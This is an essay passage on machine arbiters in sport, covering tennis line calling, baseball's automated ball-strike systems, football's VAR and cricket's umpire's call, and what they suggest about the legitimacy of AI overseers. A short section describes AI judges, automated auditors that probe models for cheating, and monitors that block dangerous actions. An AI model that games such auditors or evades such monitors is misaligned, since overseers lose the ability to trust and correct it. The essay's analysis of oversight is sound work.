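# Automated judging in sport and the legitimacy of AI overseers

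## How machines came to make rulings in sport, and what an AI overseer is

Several professional sports now use automated systems for rulings that human officials used to make alone. Cameras and software decide whether a tennis ball landed out, and they can reverse a baseball umpire's call on a pitch. A machine arbiter is a system like these, whose output settles a ruling in a contest or helps to settle it. Players, officials and fans have welcomed some machine arbiters and fought others. The difference has become interesting outside sport because developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to grade, audit and monitor other AI systems, which also depends on people taking the verdicts seriously.

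Sport turned to machines partly because the events are too fast for the eye. A tennis ball touches the court for less than a hundredth of a second, according to *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), the procedures that the International Tennis Federation (ITF) and the professional tours use to evaluate such technology. Television then let everybody see what officials missed. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, trace how this happened in American baseball. In 2001 the broadcaster ESPN began drawing the strike zone, the invisible target area over home plate, on screen, and Major League Baseball (MLB) began using a camera system to train and grade its umpires. Viewers could now be confident that an umpire was wrong, and Wang and colleagues think this prepared the way for automation.

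### Tennis

A line call in tennis decides whether the ball touched the line or the court inside it. In the older arrangement, line umpires make the calls and a chair umpire presides. Under the ITF's *Grand Slam Rulebook 2026* (2026), the chair umpire may overrule a line umpire only for a clear mistake and must do so promptly, and players may not appeal questions of fact to the tournament referee.

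Electronic line calling comes in two forms. A review system, or challenge system, gives an in-or-out decision on one selected bounce after the point has ended. At the 2026 Canadian junior nationals, players could request unlimited reviews. Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026) made the system's decision final, with the original call standing if the system could not produce one. A real-time system announces every "out" ball almost instantly, without a request.

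Most top-level tennis now uses the real-time form. Organisers first tried it at a men's event in Milan in 2017, and it spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Flashscore's *French Open set to continue with line judges for 2026 tournament*. The men's tour adopted it at all events from 2025, and three of the four Grand Slam tournaments, the sport's biggest, also use it. At Wimbledon, the system has made the "out" and "fault" calls since 2025. Line judges previously made these calls, according to ATP's *Wimbledon embraces live electronic line calling* (2024). Players there cannot challenge the system's calls. Since 2026, however, they can ask for video review of some of the chair umpire's judgements, such as whether a ball bounced twice, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026).

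The human official still has a limited backup role. On the men's tour, the chair umpire can make a call when the system fails to, and if the umpire is unsure, the players replay the point, according to the tennis site Open Court's explanation of the tour's rulebook.

The French Open still has line judges, and its umpires climb down to inspect the mark that a ball leaves in the clay. The umpire's decision stands even if a tracking system disagrees. In 2026, Casper Ruud had a set point against Joao Fonseca when the umpire ruled from the mark that Fonseca's shot had touched the baseline. Hawk-Eye, a tracking system that had no part in the ruling, later showed the ball out, The Independent reported in *Why does the French Open not have electronic line calling?* (2026).

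### How cameras track a ball

The software reconstructs a bounce from pictures that several cameras take at once. One system that the ITF approved in 2025 has eight cameras fixed around the court, four servers to process the images and two workstations that make the line calls and draw the animations (ITF, 2025). Baseball's version of Hawk-Eye has twelve high-speed cameras.

The software first finds the ball in each camera's picture. A single picture shows only that the ball lies somewhere on a straight line running out from the lens. A second camera in another place gives a second line, and the software locates the ball where the two cross, a method called triangulation. In practice the lines narrowly miss each other, because nobody can locate a camera or a blurred ball perfectly, so the software picks the point closest to all the lines together. Extra cameras help average out these errors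 and cover for any camera whose view a player blocks.

Doing this over and over produces a string of positions, each with a time. There are gaps in the string. A ball travelling at 30 metres a second covers 30 centimetres between two pictures a hundredth of a second apart, so the bounce will often fall in between. The software therefore fits a smooth path through the positions, of a kind that a ball could physically follow. Leaving out air and spin, the height of the ball's centre at time t is

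z(t) = z₀ + vt − ½gt²

where z₀ is the starting height, v the upward speed at the start and g the acceleration due to gravity. The ball first touches the ground when z(t) equals its radius. Putting that time into the matching formulas for the two horizontal directions gives the place.

Tennis then needs one more step, because the ball flattens as it lands and slides before it leaves the ground. A faster ball flattens more and slides further, so speed can decide whether it touches a line. The software estimates the area of contact and compares it with the known position of the line. Baseball has no bounce to work out, so the software finds where the ball's path crosses an upright plane at home plate and checks whether any part of the ball falls inside the zone, a rectangle scaled to the batter's height. Each of these steps has some error, so the ruling on the screen is an estimate, although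 it is presented as a plain verdict.

### Baseball

When a batter does not swing, the home-plate umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) has been part of every regular-season game since 2026, but the umpire still makes the first call every time. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, on the league's public data site, lists the rules for challenging that call. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge. Each team starts with two challenges, keeps any that succeed, and has at least one available at the start of each extra inning. If ABS disagrees with the umpire, its ruling replaces the umpire's. Among systems that keep a human involved, it is unusual for the person to decide first and the algorithm to have the final say.

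The Associated Press counted 10,557 challenges in the first season, about 4.35 a game, of which 5,686 (54%) succeeded (*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). Players challenge the calls they think are wrong, so the overturn rate is a poor measure of how accurate umpires are in general. During 2024 trials in Triple-A, the top minor league, players challenged roughly 1% of pitches. Umpire Scorecards, a website that grades every umpire, put individual umpires' accuracy between 91% and 96% in 2025.

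MLB had also tried full automation, in which ABS judged every pitch and sent the call to the umpire through an earpiece. In a 2024 league survey that Wang and colleagues report, 54% of players and coaches preferred the challenge system, 38% preferred umpires alone and only 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. These results suggest that people want more than correct calls, because full automation applies the same tracking to every pitch instead of only the few that are challenged.

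### Football

Football's video assistant referee (VAR) is a human match official who watches the broadcast footage in a separate room, with assistants and replay operators. Some automated tools support this work. Goal-line technology detects whether the ball has crossed the line, and semi-automated offside technology helps establish players' positions.

The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* of IFAB, which writes the laws of football, lets the VAR assist the referee only with a "clear and obvious error" or "serious missed incident" involving a goal, a penalty, a red card or a card shown to the wrong player. Competitions may add wrongly awarded corner kicks. The referee must first make a decision as if there were no VAR. The VAR checks every such incident without being asked, and usually says nothing. If the VAR finds a probable error, they tell the referee, who decides whether to hold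 a review. The referee would normally use a screen beside the pitch to judge something like the force of a tackle, but can usually rely on the VAR for a fact such as a player's position. Players cannot request a review, and a player who makes the television-screen gesture excessively gets a yellow card.

The FA's *Law 5 The Referee* (2026) allows technology to "assist the referee" but makes the referee's decisions on the facts of play final. This authority probably matters more for some decisions than others. A referee can look at a foul again and disagree with the VAR, but has very little basis for disputing an offside measurement.

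### Gymnastics

Judges in artistic gymnastics have a more complicated job, since they must identify the moves in a routine and mark how well the gymnast performed them. The technology company Fujitsu has been developing a Judging Support System (JSS) with the International Gymnastics Federation since 2017. The system uses 3D sensing to build a computer model of the gymnast's body in motion.

At the 2019 World Championships, JSS gave judges views from multiple angles of the pommel horse, the rings and the men's and women's vault. At a 2020 competition in Tokyo, it recognised vault elements itself, which went further than adding to what judges could see because identifying elements is part of judging. Fujitsu's *Judging Support System Co-development with FIG* lists five apparatus in official use at the 2021 championships and seven in 2022, with all ten planned for 2023. The company presents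 JSS as support for judges, who award the marks.

### Three arrangements

These systems differ more in when the machine is used, and in whether its ruling or the human's stands when the two conflict, than in their hardware.

| Arrangement | Who rules first | When the machine comes in | Who has the final say | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the official | Human | When officials consult it | Human | Semi-automated offside; gymnastics JSS |
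| Review on challenge | Human | When a contestant asks | Machine | Baseball's ABS; the Canadian junior nationals |
| Full automation with no appeal | Machine | On every call of that kind | Machine | Live line calling at Wimbledon |

The table leaves out VAR because it is one human checking another, though VAR's automated tools belong in the top row. In the middle row, the machine has less power than the column on final say might suggest. The ABS ruling is final when a pitch is challenged, but about 99 pitches in 100 are not challenged.

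### Acceptance and legitimacy

Acceptance means that people comply with a ruling or support the system that makes it, which can be observed and measured in a survey. Legitimacy is a ruling body's recognized right to decide, including in the eyes of those it rules against. Legitimacy also depends on whether there are good reasons to recognize that right, and people can support a system without having any.

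After an ABS challenge, an animation of about ten seconds shows the pitch's path and the zone from several angles, ending in a close-up of the ball and the zone's edge. Wang and colleagues interviewed eleven fans and found that the animation had contributed a lot to their trust in the system. One fan called the system "99% accurate" and said the graphic could show a single seam clipping the zone. Yet the league had published no performance metrics, and the researchers could find only two official comments on the margin of error.

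But the animation draws whatever path the software has computed, and it would look just as sharp if that path were an inch off. The fans did accept the system, but their reason for accepting it would apply equally to an inaccurate tracker. The sample was also small, with eleven fans from the researchers' own social network. ABS may still deserve their trust. It may be as accurate as they suppose, and the seven years the league spent adjusting it in response to players and umpires could be another reason to trust it. People can also reject a machine that has earned its authority.

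### AI overseers

An AI overseer is an AI system that grades, audits or monitors other AI systems. An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's answers or picks the better of two. Developers use the scores to compare and train models. An automated auditor is an AI agent that probes another model for unwanted behaviour, for example by inventing a situation in which the model could gain by cheating, and reports what it finds. A monitor watches a model while it works and flags or blocks actions that look dangerous. Developers rely on overseers mainly because models produce far more text and code than any staff could check. Models also often work faster than a person could follow, and checking some of their output takes expertise that few people have. Overseers make mistakes too, and may share some of them with the models they check.

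An auditor's report to a safety team is advice, as in the top row of the table. A judge whose scores go straight into training is close to full automation, since people look at few of the individual scores. Equivalents of the baseball challenge, where the party a ruling goes against can demand a review, are harder to find.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for why people accept some machine arbiters is that they want more correct calls and the same standard for everybody. When the ATP, which runs the men's tennis tour, announced its move to live line calling, it cited research in which fans and others in the sport ranked accuracy and consistency as the most important factors. Another explanation is that people trust a machine when they can see how far off it might be, and become suspicious when it presents a close guess as a certainty.

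The right to contest a call is a matter of procedure. Losing a call is easier to accept after a chance to have it reviewed, even when the review changes nothing. Consent concerns who chose the machine and set its rules in the first place. Players who had a say in those decisions may accept rulings that they would fight if a league or tournament had imposed the system on them.

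## The view that accuracy and impartiality earn acceptance

On this view, people accept a machine arbiter because it makes fewer mistakes than human officials and, unlike some of them, doesn't favour one side. Even players and fans who disliked the idea at first would accept the machine after watching it for a while. The Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), which runs South Korea's top professional league, relied on much the same reasoning when it decided in 2023 to have a machine call every ball and strike. It promised precise and consistent calls that would "ensure fair play", according to CBS Sports' *Korean baseball league introduces automated ball-strike system for 2024*.

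Researchers have measured officials' bias and errors in some detail. It is harder to show that people accept machines for their accuracy and impartiality, because people also get used to a machine during the years in which it proves accurate.

### Bias in human officials

Bias is easiest to measure where several judges score the same performance. If a Norwegian judge keeps giving Norwegian ski jumpers higher marks than the rest of the panel does, the quality of the jumps can't be the reason. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges in Olympic winter sports scored their compatriots higher than other judges did. The size of this bias depended on the stakes, the scrutiny the event received and how subjective the marking was, so it was probably not just unconscious warmth towards compatriots.

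Ski jumping judges tended to compensate for a colleague's national bias, and biased judges were less likely to be appointed to the Olympics. But in figure skating, judges appeared to trade votes, and biased judges were more likely to be appointed.

Research on ski jumping described by Science Norway found a nationality bias worth 0.22 points a jump for one country. Judges' marks for the same jump had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so nationality could shift a mark by almost three-quarters of that. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, thought some bias was probably inevitable in judged sports. Even so, the contrast with figure skating suggests that a sport can limit it considerably by choosing its judges well, without any machine.

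A baseball umpire calls each pitch alone, so researchers can't compare the call with a panel's. They need a record of where every pitch went, and preferably a league that replaced its umpires' judgement all at once.

### Korea hands over every pitch

The KBO did that in 2024. Its system is called ABS, like the American one, but it makes every call. The umpire only announces the result, and nobody can challenge it. Few American players and coaches wanted this arrangement when their league surveyed them that year.

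Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, collected data on 1,203,755 pitches from the 2021 to 2026 seasons. Batters did not swing at 657,201 of them, so those needed a call. Cho and Lee worked out where each pitch crossed the plate and what the call would have been under the ABS rule. Human umpires' calls matched that rule 91.4% of the time in 2022 and 91.6% in 2023. From 2024, 98.6% of calls matched it every season. Disagreements fell from about 14 to about two in an average game.

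As a measure of accuracy, the rise from 92% to 99% favours the machine, because calls in both periods are compared with the machine's own operational rule, which the umpires of 2022 had never seen. Most of the remaining 1.4% disagreement probably reflects imperfections in Cho and Lee's reconstruction, since agreement rises to 99.1% when they use the system's own list of batters' heights. The locations also come from the league's tracking data, so if a camera were two centimetres out, the call and the recorded location would both be wrong but would still agree. The figure therefore shows that the league now applies one rule almost without exception, but not how often the ball was really where the cameras recorded it.

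Cho and Lee then split the change in calls into two parts. Take M as 1 if the machine calls a given pitch a strike and 0 if it calls a ball. H is the probability that a human umpire would have called a strike on the same pitch in the same situation, and A is the average of that probability over all situations, for pitches at that spot. Then

M − H = (M − A) − (H − A)

The term M − A, which Cho and Lee call geometry, is the difference between the machine's zone and the zone that umpires usually called. The term H − A, discretion, is the amount by which an umpire departed from the usual zone because of the circumstances. Suppose umpires called strikes on 40% of pitches at some spot, but on only 33% when the batter already had two strikes, and the machine calls every pitch there a strike. For a batter with two strikes, the machine raises the chance of a called strike at that spot by 67 percentage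 points, 60 from geometry and 7 from the loss of the umpire's leniency.

**Discretion.** Three strikes put a batter out and four balls give a walk to first base, so an umpire's call matters more as the count (the tally of balls and strikes) builds up. Korean umpires favoured whoever was behind in the count. On pitches within 5.5 centimetres of the strike zone's edge, the chance of a called strike rose by 6.1 percentage points for a batter who was well ahead and fell by 6.7 points for one with two strikes. Cho and Lee detected neither tendency under ABS.

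Catcher framing, the skill of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, also disappeared. To check that it was a real skill, Cho and Lee split each season into alternating games and estimated each catcher's effect on calls separately in the two sets. Under human umpires, the correlation between the two estimates was between 0.60 and 0.81, so catchers who gained strikes in one set tended to gain them in the other. Under ABS, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

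Umpires showed less outright favouritism than a supporter of automated judging might expect. Batters with a strong record the season before were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a borderline pitch called a strike. Most of this advantage disappeared in 2024, although its estimated size depends on how finely the analysis divides the area around the plate. Umpires had no detectable bias towards the home team.

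Umpires had put the top of the strike zone at nearly the same height for everyone, about 102 centimetres for the shortest batters and 105 for the tallest. The automatic ball-strike system (ABS) scales the zone to the batter, which raised the top to 110 centimetres for the tallest group. Pitches in the upper third of the ABS zone became 13.9 percentage points more likely to be called strikes, and pitches just below the zone became 15.2 points less likely. The zone moved without getting much bigger, and *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball-Strike System in Professional Baseball* (Lee, Han and Ko, 2024) had already found the same for the system's first months.

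Taking away an umpire's discretion plausibly makes calls more impartial, but the league still decides who gets more strikes when it sets the new zone's dimensions. In 2024 the zone ran from 27.64% to 56.35% of a batter's height, and in 2025 the league lowered both limits by 0.6 percentage points. That is about a centimetre for a batter 182 centimetres tall, so a pitch at the very top of the zone could correctly be called a strike one year and a ball the next.

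All this made little difference to results. In the most affected matchup, left-handed pitchers against left-handed batters, ABS would have added 0.043 strikes per turn at bat, or one every 23 turns. A strike lowers the batting team's expected score by about 0.135 runs, so the loss comes to about 0.006 runs per turn. Framing had a larger effect, but a catcher one standard deviation better than average at it still gained only about 4.5 runs a season.

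A University of Michigan study reported in Popular Science found a larger effect, with star hitters doing worse in 2024 than the year before. Cho and Lee reproduced a large decline when they compared the ABS seasons with 2023 alone. When they added 2022 to the baseline, the decline shrank to about a quarter of the size and they could no longer distinguish it from chance. The longer baseline seems safer, since a group of players can easily have one unusually good year.

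These small effects are a slight problem for the accuracy view, because if players judged ABS by its effect on their statistics, most would hardly have noticed it.

### What Korean fans and players made of it

Fans seem to have quickly come to like ABS. In a survey of 8,000 people that the league commissioned about the 2024 season, respondents rated ABS, at 88.7%, as the new rule with the most positive effect on how the league ran, 박 reported for the news site My Daily.

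The next survey, of 4,000 people about the 2025 season, is weaker evidence than its headlines suggested. Park (2026), in *'Machines Don't Lie' ABS awareness overwhelming 94.6%*, reported that 94.6% of fans had heard of ABS and that 81.7% thought changes such as the pitch clock, a time limit between pitches, had made games better to watch. Both surveys also came from the league, after seasons with record crowds, when fans may have felt positive about most things.

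Familiarity with automated judging doesn't always increase support for it. Seton Hall University's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* reports that support for automatic umpiring in the United States fell from March 2025 to 2026, by 12 points among the public and by 5 points among fans of the major leagues.

The evidence on Korean players comes from interviews and is more mixed. In the first weeks, batters thought the zone had become too tall, and pitchers complained that it differed between stadiums. Ryu Hyun-jin, a pitcher famous for his control, said that it seemed to change from game to game even in the same stadium. Two years later, 안 (2026) recalled these complaints in *류현진도 겪었던 혼란, 안우진 ABS 적응도 진행형* and judged that ABS had settled in. More batters now hid their annoyance at a surprising strike. Ryu now signalled to the dugout to ask how far a pitch had missed,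 and was leading the league in wins.

Hiding annoyance is a weak form of acceptance, though. In April 2024, the month umpires gave a false account of a machine call, *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic* had already reported that calls went mostly unchallenged because it is hard to argue with a robot. Players in Korea have to comply, so their compliance is little evidence of whether they think the machine deserves to decide.

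Some players had doubts. In May 2026 the LG Twins' Oh Ji-hwan said that the zone varied by stadium and by pitcher, which made him question its fairness. *'If the players hadn't been pushed this far,' KBO's lack of communication* (Kim, 2026) reported that clubs' own analysts did not trust the ABS locations and checked them against other tracking systems. One club official said that in some stadiums the measurements shifted from day to day. The players wanted the league to fix ABS and talk to them about it, not to bring back the old system.

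The league had answered the same complaint two years earlier. In April 2024 it took a pitching machine to all nine stadiums, fired balls at a memory-foam board with the strike zone drawn on it, and compared the system's calls with where the balls had hit. Yoo (2024), in *KBO touts accuracy of automated ball-strike system following tests*, reported that the league concluded stadiums differed less than some teams had claimed. The test was sensible because it used a physical mark instead of the system's own data. But the league was testing its own system, and a test from 2024 can't show how the cameras performed in 2026.

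This dispute can be read as giving the accuracy view some support. The clubs were asking for the same strike zone every day, as the league had promised, and if the measurements really did drift, they had good reason to be dissatisfied. On this reading, Korean players would accept an accurate machine but suspected that theirs was not quite accurate.

Choi Ji-man's objections are harder to reconcile with this view, because a more precise camera would not resolve any of them. Choi, who played 525 games in the American major leagues before returning to Korea, said in *이건 진짜 아니다, 국제 경쟁력 떨어져* (길, 2026) that a player could at least understand an umpire's mistake. When Choi asked umpires how a certain pitch could be a strike, many said they did not know either. Choi also thought that ABS had almost eliminated pitchers who throw from a low, sideways angle, and that this would hurt Korea in international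 tournaments, which use human umpires.

The mood had softened a little by December 2026. Park Hae-min, the new president of the players' association, said players had adapted to some extent after three years. The league was planning to lower the top of the zone for 2027. Park was grateful that it had listened to players about the change, according to 길 (2026) in *선수협 박해민 신임 회장, 첫 과제는 ABS*, and his gratitude did not concern accuracy. The ten club presidents had made the original decision to adopt the system at a board meeting, according to The Korea Times' *KBO to adopt robot umpire, pitch clock in 2024* (2023).

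### Tennis gives up its line judges

Tennis is better evidence for the accuracy view because it has used the same kind of technology for two decades and players' objections have generally weakened. Serena Williams's loss to Jennifer Capriati in a 2004 US Open quarter-final, after several bad calls, did the most to get the technology adopted. Television viewers could see the mistakes on replay, but the umpire could not use the replays to correct them.

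Challenges arrived in 2006, first in Miami and then at the US Open. Roger Federer, then the best player in the world, was a well-known sceptic. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, the system ruled that a shot by Rafael Nadal was in. Federer was sure it had gone out, and he asked the umpire to switch the system off. Other players accepted challenges more readily, and challenges soon became an ordinary part of the game. Most of them failed, which regularly reminded players that their own view of the ball was not very reliable. Those reminders may have helped the machine's reputation as much as the line judges' mistakes did.

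To reduce the number of people on site during the pandemic, the US Open used live line calling in 2020 on every court except its two largest. On one of those two, Novak Djokovic hit a line judge with a ball, and officials disqualified him. A few weeks later he said the technology was now so good that he saw no reason to keep line judges. The Australian Open went without them on all its courts in 2021, and the US Open did the same later that year. Wimbledon followed in 2025, leaving the French Open as the only Grand Slam with line judges.

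Players kept complaining. At Wimbledon in 2025, Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper both doubted some of the machine's calls, but they questioned its accuracy, the standard tennis had used to justify the system.

Accuracy may be only part of the reason tennis came to accept automated line calling. The pandemic gave tournaments a reason to drop line judges that was unrelated to accuracy. Players had also spent about 14 years using the system to challenge individual calls before they were asked to give up that right. Korean baseball players had no such period in their own league. If accuracy were all that mattered, this difference should have had little effect on how the two groups received full automation. Tennis does seem to have had the easier time, though the comparison is loose because the sports and tracking systems differ.

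### Football

Accuracy rose in football too, but opposition continued. The Premier League, England's top division, says that VAR increased the share of correct decisions in key incidents from 82% to 96%. Many supporters still sing against VAR during matches, although the simple version of the accuracy view implies that they should have been pleased with it, or at least have grown less angry over the seasons.

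Offside decisions have produced some of the bitterest complaints about VAR, especially when officials disallow a goal because an attacker's shoulder or toe was a few centimetres too far forward. Two defences of the view do not explain these complaints well. The first is that VAR is a human official with a screen, so fans who suspect referees of favouring a big club can suspect the VAR of the same thing. The second is that whether a tackle deserved a red card is partly a matter of opinion, so a supporter who disagrees with the official verdict will not see a correction as a gain in accuracy. If these defences were enough, offside should cause the least trouble, because the question is mostly one of position and the officials have tracking technology to help them.

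## The view that a machine must show its margin of error

An offside ruling looks more exact on screen than it is. A television camera takes 50 pictures a second, and a player sprinting at eight metres a second moves 16 centimetres between one picture and the next. The pass is usually played between two pictures. When officials drew lines on one of those pictures and disallowed a goal by two centimetres, they were relying on a difference too small for their method to detect. The Premier League partly conceded this in 2021, when it started giving attackers the benefit of the doubt in the closest calls.

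Perhaps supporters resent false precision more than inaccuracy, and would accept a machine judge if its operators were open about its margin of error. This idea comes mainly from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University who studied Hawk-Eye soon after tennis adopted it.

### A calculation that looks like a recording

In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Collins and Evans worried most about the animation of the ball landing. Viewers naturally take it for a slow-motion replay, but the software draws it from a calculated path. Collins and Evans had met technically able science professors who had not realised this. At the 2008 Australian Open, broadcasters showed the animation of a challenged ball without the ordinary replay, so viewers had nothing to compare it with.

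Hawk-Eye's maker did publish an average error, 3.6 millimetres. But an average does not reveal how often the system misses by much more. One tracker could be 3.6 millimetres out every time, and another could have the same average while usually being within a millimetre and occasionally being three centimetres out. Collins and Evans could not find the spread of the errors anywhere. To illustrate what it might be, they assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), for which the standard deviation σ is about 1.25 times the average error:

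σ ≈ 1.25 × 3.6 mm = 4.5 mm

About one error in 20 would then exceed 9 millimetres, and one in 100 would exceed 11.7. They stressed that the real figures could differ. For instance, the physics might limit how large the errors can get, and a fast ball is probably harder to locate along its direction of travel than across it.

Their example was the Nadal shot that made Federer ask for the system to be switched off in the 2007 Wimbledon final. Hawk-Eye had put it in by one millimetre. Their assumptions allow a rough estimate of how often such a call would be wrong. If a ball near the line is as likely to land just outside as just inside, the chance that a ball measured d millimetres in was really out is

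P(out) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a ball measured one millimetre in, the chance is 41%, so the ruling is only slightly better than a coin toss. It falls to 13% at five millimetres and about 1% at ten.

Close balls like this are fairly common among challenges. The vision researcher George Mather told Collins and Evans that, of 1,380 challenges, Hawk-Eye had placed about 13% within five millimetres of the line and 25% within ten. Combined with the formula, those shares suggest that Hawk-Eye would have got roughly one challenge in 20 wrong. Line judges made far more mistakes on the same balls, and newer trackers may well do better than Hawk-Eye did then. Still, the system gave viewers the same unqualified verdict whether the risk of error was 41% or 1%.

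Collins and Evans also doubted that a millimetre meant anything at Wimbledon, where the balls are furry and the lines are paint on grass.

### What a tracker had to do to pass

The ITF's approval test also allowed for some error. Testers compared the system's measurements with the true landing points, which Collins and Evans understood to come from very high-speed cameras. The system had to call every ball correctly, except those landing within five millimetres of the line's outer edge. For those, the ITF tolerated a wrong call if the measured position was no more than ten millimetres from the true one. For example, if a ball landed four millimetres out, the system could still pass if it put the ball two millimetres in, but it failed if it put the ball eight millimetres in, because the error was then 12 millimetres.

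An evaluation used about 80 to 120 bounces, and only around a tenth of them landed within five millimetres of the line. The testers therefore had perhaps a dozen balls on which to judge how a system handled the hardest calls.

The published rule required a 100% success rate "with a tolerance of ± 5 mm", which Collins and Evans found baffling until the ITF explained it. Any test of a measuring device needs a tolerance, and this one does not seem unreasonable. But *We can be serious* (2008), the university's announcement of the research, pointed out that a tracker could pass after calling a ball in by one millimetre when it was out by five, and few spectators would have guessed this.

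### The proposals and the maker's reply

Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to show the uncertainty on screen, as a circle around the ball or a percentage beside it, and commentators to explain it. They also wanted a "health warning" on every simulation, possibly required by law. When the system's confidence in a call fell below a threshold, such as 99%, the rule in tennis could be to call the ball in, replay the point or leave the decision to the umpire. They guessed that most neutral viewers of the 2007 final would rather have seen the point replayed.

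Under their other, stranger proposal, the Automated Decision Principle, machines would reduce the random errors people make when their attention lapses or somebody blocks their view, but keep people's systematic errors, which all go in the same direction. For example, a fast ball can brush the line, skid and come up beyond it, so that everybody sees it land out. Collins and Evans thought the machine should call that ball out too, because tennis had always been played that way. Nadal's shot would have been out under their principle even if it really was a millimetre in.

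Adjusting the machine's ruling is harder to defend than showing an error bar, because the ruling would be deliberately false. The size of the adjustment would also have to depend on the speed of the ball. Players who had hit the line would have a fair complaint.

Collins and Evans also noticed that the margin of error could stop mattering. In cricket, a ball counts as having hit the wicket if it knocks off one of the bails, two small pieces of wood balanced on top. When a ball grazes the wicket without knocking off a bail, players regard it as bad luck rather than a measurement error. If tennis came to define "in" as whatever the tracker reports, players might treat a surprising call the same way.

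In its analysis of the Federer call, Hawk-Eye Innovations admitted that it could not "prove conclusively" that the ball was one millimetre in, and gave the skid as a reason why people had seen it out. Its managing director, Paul Hawkins, said that the company did not claim to get every call right, according to Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008). Hawkins added that no system could have zero error, partly because picking out the exact moment of first contact from the test camera's pictures is slightly subjective. This means that the reference testers used also had a small error.

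Hawkins nevertheless dismissed the study and suggested that a disagreement with the Cardiff team had motivated it. *Keeping the hawkeye on the ball*, the This is Hampshire article that reported his response, traced the 3.6-millimetre figure to an ITF test in 2006. Stuart Miller of the ITF had a more interesting objection. He told Sports Video Group that the technology was there to give players the best chance of a correct call, and that he was not convinced anyone should use it to teach the public about science. That reasonably answers the educational part of the proposal, but it doesn't explain why players should not know how uncertain a call was.

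### Presumptive and transparent justice

Collins later argued in a 2010 paper (abstract on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page) that justice in sport is different from accuracy. Collins, Evans and Christopher Higgins developed the argument in their book *Bad Call* (2016). Crowds once presumed that the umpire was right, because the umpire was trained, stood closer to the play and usually had the best view. The book calls this presumptive justice. Television replays ended that presumption by giving everyone at home a better view than the official's. Spectators now expect transparent justice, where they can see for themselves that the ruling matches what happened.

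Spectators who watch a tracking animation may believe they are checking the machine's estimate, but the animation only shows them that estimate. Collins and his co-authors called this false transparency. They preferred ordinary replays, and Collins said that football could use them without slowing the game and that they would restore respect for referees, according to *Bad call*, Cardiff University's announcement of the book. Football has since introduced replays through VAR, and referees have not obviously gained much respect. Collins could fairly reply that VAR reviews are often slow, and that supporters inside the stadium see little of what the officials are looking at.

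### Cricket's "umpire's call"

Collins and Evans held up cricket as an example. In the same announcement, Collins praised the sport for recognising that trackers have a "region of uncertainty" and for using the technology to support umpires rather than overrule them.

A batter in cricket is out if the ball hits the wicket, which is three upright stumps with bails on top. The batter can also be out "leg before wicket" if a leg stops a ball that would otherwise have hit the wicket. This is the hardest decision in cricket because the umpire and the software both have to estimate the path the ball would have taken.

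Hawkins described a test in which a machine bowled thousands of balls and the software tracked each one until about two metres before the stumps. The software predicted the point of impact to within about five millimetres. When a ball hits the leg very soon after bouncing, the software has less of the path to measure, and Hawkins put the error at up to 20 millimetres. Dennis Lillee, a former Australian fast bowler, objected that no system could predict whether a ball would skid or hit a crack in the ground, the Mail & Guardian reported. Hawkins answered that the software follows the ball after the bounce, so its measurements already include the effect of the ground. This answers most of Lillee's objection, though it is least convincing for balls that hit the leg almost as soon as they land.

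Teams can ask for a limited number of reviews of the umpire's decisions. If the software projects that the ball would have missed the stumps, the batter is not out. If at least half of the ball would have hit them, the batter is out. If less than half would have hit, the result is "umpire's call" and the original decision stands. A similar rule applies to where the ball struck the batter.

The middle band matches the tracker's margin of error only loosely, although that is the usual explanation for it. A cricket ball is about 72 millimetres across, so the band is about 36 millimetres wide, several times the typical error that Hawkins gave. The band also lies entirely on one side of the edge. A ball projected to miss by one millimetre counts as a clear miss and overturns an "out" decision, even though the tracker isn't accurate to a millimetre. The rule makes better sense as a compromise that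 corrects obvious mistakes and otherwise leaves the umpire's decision in place.

Many players and viewers dislike the compromise. Two batters can face identical balls and get opposite results because one umpire gave the batter out and the other didn't. The graphic may show the ball hitting the stumps while the batter stays in. Virat Kohli, then India's captain, complained in 2021 that this was confusing and that a ball hitting the stumps should be out. The International Cricket Council's cricket committee kept the rule that year, citing the element of prediction in the technology and the umpire's role as the decision-maker.

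In a stranger dispute in 2024, England's Zak Crawley was out on umpire's call in Rajkot, although the picture on the screen seemed to show the ball missing the stumps. England's captain, Ben Stokes, said afterwards that officials had told the team that the calculation was right and the picture was wrong. He wanted umpire's call scrapped. Cricket's review system shows more of its uncertainty than tennis's does, but that did not help players who were shown a faulty picture.

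### Why India held out

For eight years, India's cricket board refused to use the review system in most of its matches. The national team had got most of its review requests wrong in the first trial, in Sri Lanka in 2008. ESPNcricinfo reported that Hawkins attributed the team's later reluctance to a lack of understanding, and was confident of changing minds if he could explain the technology. The 2008 series had used a rival tracker, Virtual Eye.

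The 2011 World Cup did little to reassure India. The rules then limited the use of ball tracking when the ball had struck the batter more than 2.5 metres from the stumps, because a longer projection is less reliable. India thought it had England's Ian Bell out, and the screen showed the ball hitting the stumps, but Bell had been beyond that distance, so the umpire's "not out" stood. India's captain, MS Dhoni, objected to the mixing of technology with human judgement. On the view that machines should show their margin of error, the rule was good practice because it kept tracking from overturning the umpire where it was known to be less reliable, though to India it looked arbitrary.

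The board's main public argument was that the system was not foolproof. The board agreed to a trial in late 2016, after Hawk-Eye had made improvements. Openness about error had not persuaded it before then, and an opponent who insists on certainty can always cite a published margin of error as a reason to refuse.

### American fans who saw no error bar

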